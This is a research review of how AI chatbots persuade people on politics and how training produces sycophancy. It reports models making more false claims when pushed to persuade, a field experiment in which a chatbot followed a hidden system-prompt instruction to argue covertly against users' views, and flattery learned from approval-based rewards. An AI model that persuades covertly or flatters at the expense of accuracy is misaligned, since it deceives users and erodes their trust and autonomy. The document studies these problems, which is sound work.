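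Model size mattered less than many people had feared. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model with a hundred times the computing power of the largest ones they tested would gain 3.19 points, less than the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o. Among the commercial models, they found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness, although differences in post-training could have hidden one.

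In the published version, Hackenburg and colleagues report that post-training and prompting increased the persuasive effect by "as much as 51 and 27%", respectively. These are relative increases, so the 27% for prompting means that the average shift rose from 8.34 points to 10.60.

### Do facts do the persuading?

The researchers gave the models eight instructions on how to argue. One told the model to tell stories, another to appeal to the participant's moral values, and another to listen at length before arguing. The instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best. Telling the model to make moral appeals or to listen first worked less well than simply telling it to be persuasive.

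Hackenburg and colleagues attribute this result to information density, the number of checkable factual claims a chatbot makes per conversation. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts and fewer than 10 under the other instructions. On average, each extra claim was associated with a further shift of 0.30 points. Differences in information density accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness across all the versions and instructions the researchers tried, and for 75 percent among commercial models.

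The election study had a similar result. Vargiu and Nai report that, of 27 rhetorical strategies, supplying facts was among the strongest predictors of success. When Lin and colleagues stopped the model from using facts, it became much less persuasive.

It is still unclear whether the facts themselves change minds. The researchers randomly assigned instructions, and telling a chatbot to use evidence may also make it sound more confident or write more. Across the eight instructions, the correlation between information density and persuasion was 0.76, but the margin of error runs from 0.05 to 0.99. Chen and colleagues raise a similar doubt about the election study, because forbidding a model to use facts may make it worse at conversation in general.

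They also tested the same instruction to use facts on newer models, and it gave no overall advantage. GPT-5 raised the share of people on its side by 20.4 percentage points when simply told to persuade, but by only 11.0 points when told to use facts. GPT-4.1 was also less persuasive with the instruction. Claude and Grok were slightly more persuasive with it, but the differences could be due to chance.

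To find out why, Chen and colleagues had a language model rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies. Shifts were no larger in conversations with more named sources and numbers. They were largest when the chatbot suggested an action, such as phoning a state representative, and smallest when it rebutted the participant. As with the manipulative cues in Google DeepMind's study, these are only correlations. The chatbot may be more likely to suggest a phone call to someone who is already changing their mind.

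The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. A chatbot can make ten factual claims without naming a source, so Chen and colleagues' ratings don't measure quite the same thing as a count of claims. Newer models may also offer plenty of facts without being asked. In Chen and colleagues' transcripts, the plain instruction produced a mix of factual claims and moral appeals, and the instruction to use facts displaced the moral appeals. Adding facts probably makes a chatbot more persuasive if it uses few of them, but the newer results give little reason to think that adding more will always help.

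### What happens to accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also had a language model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. Its ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. Counting scores above 50 as accurate, 81 percent of the claims were accurate.

Accuracy usually fell when persuasiveness rose. The later version of GPT-4o made accurate claims about 12.5 percentage points less often than the earlier one. When told to use facts, it got 62 percent of its claims right, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. GPT-4.5 dropped from 70 to 56 percent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 percent in another. Using the reward model to choose replies made the Llama models 2.2 points less accurate. Imitating persuasive conversations made them more accurate but not more persuasive.

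The researchers then used a statistical model to predict which 500 conversations would be the most persuasive. These moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among those who had disagreed at the start. The chatbots made 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7 percent of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16 percent of them inaccurate, in an average conversation. Participants therefore heard six or seven inaccurate claims in each of the most persuasive conversations, and about one in an average conversation.

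These chatbots may persuade so well because they make false claims, or the false claims may be a side effect of making so many claims. Rand favours the second explanation. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," he told Science News. He thinks a chatbot that has to keep producing facts eventually runs out of good ones.

Hackenburg and colleagues told one version of Llama to make information up, and it was no more persuasive than the same model with the ordinary instruction to use facts. Across all their test conditions, they also found that, for a given total number of claims, a larger number of false ones didn't go with a larger shift in opinion.

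The first test is weaker than it seems because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the two groups of participants heard almost equally accurate arguments. The second compares averages, so it can't rule out that a few well-chosen falsehoods make a difference, especially on issues where the facts favour the other side. So far, false claims seem to persuade about as well as true ones, and nobody has shown that they persuade better. A campaign may therefore lose little by being accurate, but the public isn't protected from a campaign that doesn't care about accuracy, because its false claims would probably be about as persuasive as true ones.

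In the election study, Lin and colleagues told their model to be factual, and most of its claims were accurate, but chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. An automated fact-checker and politically balanced groups of ordinary people both found this difference. Gordon Pennycook, another senior author, notes that social media users on the right also share more inaccurate information. The models may have learned this pattern from their training text, but the study doesn't show its source.

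Fact-checking also misses one-sided selections of true claims, which, as Rand told Waldron, "can still mislead by omission".

### Does it help to know the listener?

Microtargeting means tailoring a message to a person or a narrow group. Many people expected it to be the main danger of AI persuasion, because a language model can write a different message for every voter at almost no cost. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether it works.

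Several studies found that messages were more persuasive when tailored to the person receiving them. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz and colleagues (2024) had people read AI-written political messages. Participants rated messages that matched their own ideology as more persuasive, and were willing to give a little more money to politicians who used them. A participant who was one standard deviation more liberal would give about $2 more out of $100 to a politician with a liberal message than to one with a conservative message. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative AI*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) found that ads tailored to a person's personality worked better than untailored ads. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 was more persuasive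 than human opponents in short online debates when it had basic personal details about the other debater, but had no clear advantage without them.

Other researchers found little or no benefit from tailoring messages to individuals. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 participants' data as it wrote to them. Its messages were persuasive, but the tailored ones were no more persuasive than the generic ones. Argyle and colleagues also found no clear benefit from customising messages. The large British study tried three methods of tailoring, including a reward model that was given each participant's age, education, party and reasons for their view. Tailoring increased persuasion by an average of 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point.

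Some of the conflict comes from what the experiments compared and measured. Matz and colleagues compared messages that matched the reader with messages that didn't. A liberal may well prefer a liberal message to a conservative one, but this doesn't show that it would beat a good generic one. Participants also judged how persuasive a message was, and people can admire an argument without changing their minds. Hackenburg and colleagues compared personalised chatbots with ordinary ones and measured changes of opinion.

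Ordinary chatbots also personalise to some extent, because they respond to what people write. If someone says they oppose a higher minimum wage because their brother runs a café, the chatbot can talk about cafés without having been given any personal data beforehand. Salvi and colleagues' debates followed a fixed format that left less room for this, which may be why supplying personal details made more difference there.

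Sample size probably explains the rest, since reliably detecting an effect of half a point takes tens of thousands of participants. Together, the experiments suggest that personal data make a chatbot slightly more persuasive, but that most of its effect comes from generic arguments. They don't show how persuasive a model could be with much better data. Hackenburg and colleagues' models had about as much information on each person as fits in a questionnaire, while a chatbot company may hold years of a user's private conversations.

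### Chatbots and human persuaders

Comparing a chatbot with a person is fairer than comparing it with an ad, because a person can also reply. Schoenegger and colleagues made this comparison in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025). Participants took an online quiz while either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to talk them into a particular answer. The human persuaders could earn a bonus for succeeding. Claude succeeded more often, both when instructed to argue for correct answers, which raised participants' scores, and when instructed to argue for wrong ones, which lowered them.

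The result may not apply to politics. Few people are attached to their answers in a quiz, and the human persuaders were not professionals. An experienced canvasser who knows the neighbourhood might do better than someone recruited online.

Speed may give chatbots part of their advantage. In the median conversation of Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the participant typed 68 words and the chatbot wrote 614. Few people could produce that much relevant argument in a few minutes. Jillian Fisher, a researcher at the University of Washington, suggested to Science News that chatbots also benefit because people see humans as more fallible than machines. But Waldron describes a study in which chatbots' arguments weakened belief in conspiracy theories even when participants thought they were talking with a human expert, so in that case people responded to the arguments rather than to the authority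 of a machine.

### Differences between models

Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment in November 2025 with 6,157 people and four of the strongest models of the time. Each chatbot argued against the participant's view on either immigration or the minimum wage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share of people who took its side by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. An earlier version of Claude had also come first in August.

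The gap between Claude and Grok is too large to be due to chance, at least on the minimum wage, where the estimates are most precise. The gap between Claude and GPT-5 might well be due to chance. Developers have since replaced all four models, so the ranking is mainly useful as evidence that models of similar ability can differ in persuasiveness.

All four models were more persuasive when they argued for the policies, which Democrats tend to favour, than when they argued against them. For Claude the figures were 26.2 and 11.8 points. The difference may have more to do with the participants than with the models. The models argued for a policy to people who had opposed it, and opponents on Prolific may have held weaker views than supporters.

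Chen and colleagues conclude that general gains in ability have made models much more persuasive. They note that an earlier study in a similar setting found no significant difference between a chatbot using Claude 3.5 and human persuasion. The inference is reasonable, but it relies on comparing separate experiments. Grok 4 also doesn't fit the pattern well, since it scored highly on tests of knowledge and reasoning at its release but was the least persuasive of the group.

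Across both experiments, the only refusal came in one conversation where Claude declined to argue for one side and set out both instead. A campaign that asked any of these models to argue for an ordinary policy could have expected it to comply.

### How long the effect lasts, and whether people act on it

Most of the effect fades within a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants a month after they had talked with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 percent of the original shift remained. About a third remained in the election study. Neither study shows how much of the effect lasts beyond that, or how much would last if people heard opposing arguments in the meantime, as they would in a real campaign.

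It is less clear whether a change of opinion leads to action. In Canada and Poland, voting intentions moved by about 10 points along with attitudes, but people don't always vote as they say they will. In Google DeepMind's experiments, the chatbot had smaller effects on what people did than on what they believed. *AI can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports a more positive result.

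Acting during an experiment is also easier than acting later. Participants can sign a petition with one click while the argument is still fresh, but they may not vote until weeks later, when two-thirds of the effect has worn off. If the American result faded at that rate, the 3.9-point shift among Trump voters would shrink to about 1.3 points after a month.

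## How much do chatbots persuade people in ordinary use?

The participants in those experiments discussed politics with a chatbot because researchers paid them to. In ordinary use, a chatbot can change someone's view of a policy only if the policy comes up, and people mostly use chatbots for help with work, homework or errands.

Political scientists often split persuasion into two steps, following John Zaller's 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. A person must first receive a message, by coming across it and taking it in, and then accept it. As with the leaflets on postal voting, the average effect on a population depends on both steps, but a survey experiment measures only acceptance.

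### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot for a field experiment to measure both steps. They emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. The chatbot could search the web and hold spoken conversations, and participants could import their preferences from an AI they already used. For four weeks the researchers paid participants to do ordinary tasks with it, such as planning trips. This gave them time to get used to the chatbot, whereas people in survey experiments talk with an unfamiliar one, which may be less persuasive. Participants' average trust in the chatbot rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

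The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of the participants into three groups for eight weeks. A control group of 1,106 kept the ordinary chatbot. Another 1,422 used a chatbot whose system prompt included a confidential instruction to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income (regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone). The chatbot was to wait for a natural opening, such as a question about jobs or taxes, and add one or two sentences making its case, at most once per conversation. The remaining 632 used the ordinary chatbot and then, in the final survey, had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. The other two groups chatted about autumn in that survey instead.

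Velez and colleagues chose basic income to give the hidden argument a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm views on it, and it fits into many everyday conversations about money and work. AI companies also have a plausible motive to promote it, as a response to possible job losses from AI.

| | Hidden argument over eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
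| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift on a yes-or-no version of one question | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The yes-or-no figures come from a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, with neutral answers counted as a no. On that question, the margin of error for the hidden argument's effect runs from a 1.6-point loss to a 3.7-point gain, so the true effect may be zero. The 0.034 figure, which uses three questions, is more precise but only just passes the usual test of statistical significance. In weekly surveys during the eight weeks, the researchers detected no effect and no sign that one was building up.

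An effect of 0.034 standard deviations is small, but so are the effects of most campaigning. Velez and colleagues compare it to the effect of campaign advertisements on a candidate's popularity. Campaigns spend heavily on advertisements, whereas a company can add a paragraph to its own chatbot's system prompt for almost nothing.

### Why the hidden argument did so little

Many people in the hidden-argument group never saw basic income mentioned. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the group to see at least one mention, but after five weeks only a third had. They therefore added an economics story to the chatbot's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page, in all three groups. By the end, 60 percent of the hidden-argument group had seen a mention. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken another 11 weeks. Even with the new features, basic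 income came up in only about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations.

Chatbots that mentioned basic income didn't always argue for or against it. The models more readily made a case for it than against it, and when arguing against it they often began by acknowledging its benefits. Only 44 percent of the group had a conversation in which the chatbot clearly argued its assigned side.

Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on the people who did receive an argument. Among those who answered the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who received an argument in at least one conversation by 51 percentage points. If the instruction had no effect on anyone else, that 51 percent accounts for the whole average shift of 0.034 standard deviations. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations per person reached, known as the complier average causal effect.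 This estimate is too high if hedged mentions, which don't count as arguments here, also persuaded people.

The argument reached a share of 0.51 of the group. If each person reached had moved by 0.36, as in the open conversation, the group's average shift would have been about 0.18 (0.51 × 0.36). The actual shift was less than a fifth of that. Limited reach therefore cut the effect roughly in half, and it fell further because the people who received the argument mostly didn't accept it. This second loss was the larger one.

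The hidden argument was much shorter. The sentences that named basic income came to 54 words in a typical conversation with a hidden argument, compared with 212 in the open conversation. A passing remark in a chat about a household budget also gives the user little reason to respond, so the chatbot has no chance to answer objections.

Part of the gap comes from timing. Participants in the open conversation gave their views minutes afterwards, while someone in the hidden-argument group might have seen the last mention weeks earlier. If the effect of the open conversation faded as quickly as in the large British study, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.14 after a month, only twice the effect on people the hidden argument reached. The researchers had planned a survey four weeks later that could have tested this, but they cancelled it because the hidden argument's effect was so small.

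Some of their other results also suggest that the effect fades. Among participants whose conversations had offered an opening to bring up basic income in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect was 0.14 per person reached. These people may have differed from the rest in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Repeating the message doesn't seem to have made it more persuasive. The researchers used each participant's earlier conversations to predict how many chances the chatbot would get to deliver it. The third of participants with the most predicted chances had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. However, because the overall effect was so small, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from repetition.

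Secrecy alone doesn't explain the weak result. During the first four weeks, Velez and colleagues ran a separate test in which they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. Half got a version with a hidden instruction to stress social media's benefits for mental health, and half got a balanced version. The slanted version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced one. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later and had nearly vanished by nine weeks. A chatbot with a hidden aim can therefore be fairly persuasive when the conversation is already about the subject of that aim, which matters for people who bring up politics themselves.

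### What the users noticed

Participants weren't told which version they had, but those in the hidden-argument group were more likely than the control group to think the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Each difference was small, about 0.13 points on a five-point scale, but larger than the 0.05-point change in their views on basic income.

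Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that tries hidden persuasion may lose customers. The evidence is mixed. The participants sent about as many messages as the control group and trusted the chatbot just as much, but they were being paid to hold ten conversations a week and so had a reason to stay. People may also put up with more from a chatbot that holds years of their work than from one they have used for three months.

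A chatbot that argued harder would probably appeal less to users and be easier to detect. Participants found the openly persuasive conversation far more biased than the one with the hidden argument. The researchers also compared replies to 437 real opening messages. A reward model, which predicts what users will like, scored the hidden-argument replies higher than those written under the openly persuasive instruction. A company that wanted a larger effect would have to raise politics more often or press its case more forcefully, and users and outside auditors would find either easier to spot. When xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about South Africa into unrelated conversations in May 2025, people noticed almost at once.

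### How often politics comes up

A company can avoid this trade-off if users bring up politics themselves. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives some idea of how often they do. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, analysed 250,000 American conversations from one week in late September. About 5.75 percent touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51 percent were specifically about elections or voting. Users asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01 percent, or roughly 25 conversations. Velez and colleagues found a similar share of election conversations on their own chatbot, where they classed 0.74 percent as about the midterms.

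Even a subject that dominates the news may seldom come up in conversations with a chatbot. On the same chatbot, 0.04 percent of conversations were about abortion, 0.3 percent about immigration and 0.7 percent about the war in Iran. Everyday questions about money and work made up 4.5 percent.

These rates rise as a vote approaches. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis in a newsletter on AI and politics, used Anthropic's data from April and May 2026 to compare eight states that held primaries in May with 22 that voted later. A primary raised the share of conversations about politics by about 20 percent, from a base of around half a percent. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5 percent of American conversations on Election Day were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the September rate. The effect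 of a conversation just before voting has little time to fade, so the one-month figures may understate how much of it remains when people vote.

Measuring political use as a share of conversations also makes it look rarer than it is. If every user had a hundred conversations a month and asked about the ballot in one of them, only 1 percent of conversations would be about the election, even though every user had asked about it. Counting people gives a higher figure. A Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 U.S. adults in mid-October found that 8 percent use AI chatbots for election information (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). About half of American adults use chatbots, according to other Pew figures in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), so the 8 percent amounts to about one chatbot user in six.

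Most people who discuss politics with chatbots want facts. Free Systems found that only 3 percent of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. But some voters rely on chatbots much more when deciding how to vote. NPR describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, who explained his principles to ChatGPT and then spent hours going through his ballot with it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Californian who faced 61 candidates for governor, uploaded his ballot to Claude and asked which candidates best matched his values.

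Velez and colleagues point out that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and that such people are usually the hardest to persuade. That may hold for a presidential race, but it is less convincing for judicial races and ballot measures, where even an engaged voter may know nothing about the choices. Anthropic found that users were much more likely to ask for help with a decision in these contests, and earlier experiments suggest that chatbots can persuade people most in them.

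### From rare conversations to votes

To combine the two steps in an invented example, suppose 5 in every 1,000 users have a conversation that makes them 21 percentage points more likely to support a ballot measure, the same effect as the open conversation about basic income. The average shift across all 1,000 users is 5 ÷ 1,000 × 21, or about 0.1 percentage points.

If a million people vote and chatbot users are typical of them, that comes to about 1,050 people who switch from no to yes. Each switch moves a vote from one side to the other, so the margin changes by about 2,100 votes. That would be enough to narrowly pass a measure that was going to lose by 2,000 votes, but it would not change the result of a contest decided by 50,000.

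Even the narrow result depends on two generous assumptions. The first is that all the conversations push people in the same direction, whereas rival chatbots, or rival campaigns using them, might cancel each other out. The second is that the effect lasts until people vote. If only a third of the effect remains by then, the gap changes by 700 votes.

The share of users reached could also be higher. If it were 80 in 1,000, to match Pew's 8 percent, the average shift would be about 1.7 points, enough to decide many contests. But that estimate assumes the 21-point effect of a chatbot instructed to argue for one side. Someone who asks an ordinary chatbot where the candidates stand on housing doesn't have that kind of conversation unless the company, or someone else, has slanted the answers. To produce a 1.7-point average shift, a widely used chatbot would have to argue openly for one side with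 millions of voters, which would be hard to keep secret.

### Campaigns that start the conversation

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that a growing number of campaigns in the 2026 midterms used chatbots to start text conversations with voters. The campaign gives a language model approved material and instructions on how to talk to people. The chatbot can then hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat who used the chatbot texts while running in a heavily Republican part of West Virginia, told CBS News he was "personally pretty against AI" but saw the texts as another way to make people feel that someone was listening.

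Texting reaches many more people, but they still have to reply. If a campaign texted 100,000 voters, 2% had a full conversation, and support among those voters rose by 21 percentage points, the campaign would gain 420 supporters, or 0.42 points across everyone it texted. The true gain might well be smaller, because the voters most willing to chat with a candidate's chatbot may already support the candidate. Voters also know who is texting them, which gives them a reason for caution that users of a secretly slanted assistant lack.

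Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, compared chatbots with traditional campaigning by combining two survey experiments with a simulation of a real campaign. They counted both the cost of getting people into a conversation and the effect of having one. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reports their estimate that a chatbot costs $48 to $75 for each voter it persuades, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

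Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that chatbots probably don't pose a substantial threat to democratic societies today, because traditional methods are much easier to scale up. A campaign with more money can buy more advertising, but it can't easily find more people willing to discuss policy with a chatbot, which limits the value of a low price per persuaded voter. The researchers expect the risk to grow as more people use chatbots. AI texting is an early attempt to draw more people into these conversations.

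Campaigns are also trying to reach voters through the chatbots they already use. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that strategists have begun to publish more material in formats that chatbots favour, such as bullet points. A voter who asks a neutral question might receive a campaign's own wording in the answer.

### Do laboratory effects transfer?

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that chatbots can be very persuasive in experiments, but calls this the "easy" part. Getting someone's attention is hard, and changing an established view is harder still, so Simon expects these difficulties to limit the influence of chatbots for the foreseeable future. The researchers who ran the large British study similarly qualified their own results, warning that long conversations full of information may be the hardest thing to achieve in the real world, according to LSE,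 the university where one of them works.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if every campaign and intelligence agency can use a technology more persuasive than the best human persuaders, its effects should be visible by now, and finds no evidence of them. This is a good argument against very large effects but a weak one against small effects, because too many other things move voters for an election result to reveal a shift of a tenth of a point, or even a whole point.

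The best evidence on the other side comes from an experiment with real donations. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how well AI systems and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm raised money for Save the Children. The AI systems were nearly three times as effective. Laboratory persuasion can therefore change what people do as well as what they say in a survey. But the participants had already agreed to take part in a study, so the experiment tests only whether people accept a message. It doesn't contradict Simon, who mainly doubts whether people would receive one.

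The field experiment fits Simon's view, but it tested only one way of using a chatbot to persuade people. The chatbot's instruction was deliberately restrained. A determined company could go further, and it could also use post-training to make the model more persuasive, which Velez and colleagues didn't try. Post-training alone would be unlikely to close the gap, however. A gain as large as the best in the British experiments would raise the overall effect from 0.034 to about 0.05 standard deviations, and it wouldn't give the chatbot more opportunities to persuade.

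The experiment's focus on a single issue matters more. Velez and colleagues expect hidden persuasion to work even less well on polarised subjects such as immigration, where people's views are firmer. But a company could slant answers on many subjects toward one party. Each answer might have very little effect, but the company would have an opportunity to persuade in far more than 3.4 percent of conversations. The researchers reply that a broad slant would give outside auditors many more chances to detect it. Their experiment can't settle whether such a slant would persuade anyone.

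The participants weren't typical voters either. About half were registered Democrats, compared with 39 percent of all registered voters in the three states, and 83 percent had voted in 2024. They also knew the study might show them persuasive material, which may have made them wary. But they were paid for ten conversations a week, which probably gave the chatbot more chances to persuade them than it would have had with ordinary users.

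Some kinds of influence develop too slowly to measure in an eight-week experiment. Someone who has confided in a chatbot for years may respond to its opinions differently from someone who has used it for a month. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) agrees that AI probably doesn't yet out-persuade professionals in the real world. But Linch also counts relationship-building and the gradual shaping of people's preferences as persuasion, and thinks researchers understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity.

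Growing use is the most straightforward reason to expect larger effects. If twice as many people consult a chatbot about their ballots, a slanted chatbot will reach twice as many voters, even if it becomes no better at arguing. Velez and colleagues want future tests to measure how often people encounter persuasive content in ordinary use, as well as how persuasive it is. AI companies can best measure this because they hold the conversations. Anthropic's figures show how often users ask about elections, but detecting persuasion would also require measuring how far the answers lean to one side.

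## How can product design and training steer users without an attacker?

In the eight-week field experiment, the chatbot argued about basic income because researchers had told it to. A chatbot can also steer users when nobody, including the company behind it, is trying to make them believe anything in particular. Its training may have rewarded agreeable answers, or its designers may have built it to keep people talking.

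### How approval turns into flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. The usual explanation starts with the answers developers reward during post-training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), several reward signals score each response on criteria such as correctness, safety and whether users like it.

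Suppose a user writes "I vote on Wednesday, right?" when the election is on Tuesday. One draft reply corrects the date, and another says "Yes, you're all set!" If 55 in 100 users would give the second reply a thumbs-up and only 45 would give the first reply one, training on thumbs-ups alone favours the reply that confirms the wrong date. The score doesn't record why people approved, so over many rounds of training the model learns whatever earns approval, which includes being clear and correct but can also include praise and reassurance. Choosing between finished models can have the same result. A company that tests two versions and releases the one users prefer may release the more flattering one, even if it trained neither on approval.

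OpenAI's account of its mistake in April 2025 fits this explanation. On 25 April the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. On 27 April staff rewrote the system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day they began to restore the previous version.

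OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and relied on the users' reactions. Those reactions were unlikely to expose the problem, because user approval had probably helped to cause it. OpenAI's diagnosis, which it called an early assessment, doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

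### Is approval really the cause?

Two studies from late 2026 cast doubt on the simplest explanation, that people prefer flattery and models learn it from them. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of human choices between chatbot answers. In one, the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival 35.5 percent of the time and less agreeable 24.9 percent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment. It was often largest where the user was right and deserved agreement.

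However, the choice of raters seems to matter a great deal. When users made mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, voters on Chatbot Arena, an open website, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. Annotators for Community Alignment, a five-country study of how values differ, leaned slightly against it.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, examined when sycophancy appears during training. They tested three open models whose developers had released a copy from every stage. After the models had learned to imitate example answers, but before any preference training, their scores on three sycophancy tests were already at least 92 percent as high as they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice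 of training material may be more to blame than users' tastes.

The three models are small and, unlike GPT-4o, weren't trained on ratings from users of a live product. Raters' preferences may also have influenced the models before preference training, since developers take some of their example answers from existing models. The study suggests that preference training is unlikely to be the main source of sycophancy in these models, but it doesn't rule out thumbs-up ratings as a cause in GPT-4o.

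A model can learn to flatter even without human approval, since some developers have a second language model grade its answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy, and some of the rules rewarded answers that "validate their views". They trained a small Llama model on rules for 20 such values. It agreed inappropriately in 39.9 percent of tests, compared with 36.9 percent after training on rules that favoured the opposite values. The researchers had picked values likely to show the effect. When they chose values at random, some made the model more sycophantic and others made it less so.

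### How sycophantic are models in 2026?

Agreeing with a user is a problem only when the user is wrong or the matter is in doubt, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted agreement only with claims that needed correction or qualification. They sent 3,298 test messages to 14 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 percent in the best model to 47.88 percent in the worst.

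Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user raised the rate in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. A chatbot that remembers its user may therefore flatter that user more, although the profiles were synthetic and the researchers wrote the messages to elicit agreement.

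Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that users asked for guidance on a personal decision in about 6 percent of a million real conversations from March and April 2026. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9 percent of these, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when the user pushed back. Anthropic used these patterns to write practice conversations for its next models. In a deliberately difficult test, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor on relationships, though other changes to the model may have contributed.

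Reducing flattery can go too far. When Anthropic released Sonnet 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model was markedly less sycophantic but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which discourage the user excessively.

All these rates depend on how they are measured. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points to evidence that a model's score can change substantially when the user asks a question instead of making an assertion. It also warns that researchers often rely on automated graders without checking them against human judgement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did check their grader, and it matched people's verdicts about 92 percent of the time.

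### What agreement does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than human advisers did. They also had 800 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a non-sycophantic one. On seven-point scales, people in the sycophantic group rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers 9 percent higher, trusted it more and were keener to use it again. A company choosing between the two versions by user ratings would therefore have released the sycophantic one.

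Ratings from real users raise the same concern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The most common severe risk was distortion of beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-ups than usual. A grader identified these risks from transcripts, so most of the users may have come to no harm.

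The evidence on political opinions is weaker. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss policies such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. In a separate test in which a user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the version instructed to put accuracy first was right 81.9 percent of the time, compared with 59.6 percent for the ordinary version and 8.7 percent for the most sycophantic one. Yet participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others.

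The four versions didn't differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions, but with about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a modest effect. More people became less confident with the accurate version than with the ordinary one. Naveed and Fain also cite an earlier study by Rathje and colleagues in which sycophantic political conversations made people's attitudes more extreme and certain.

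### Companion apps and the long goodbye

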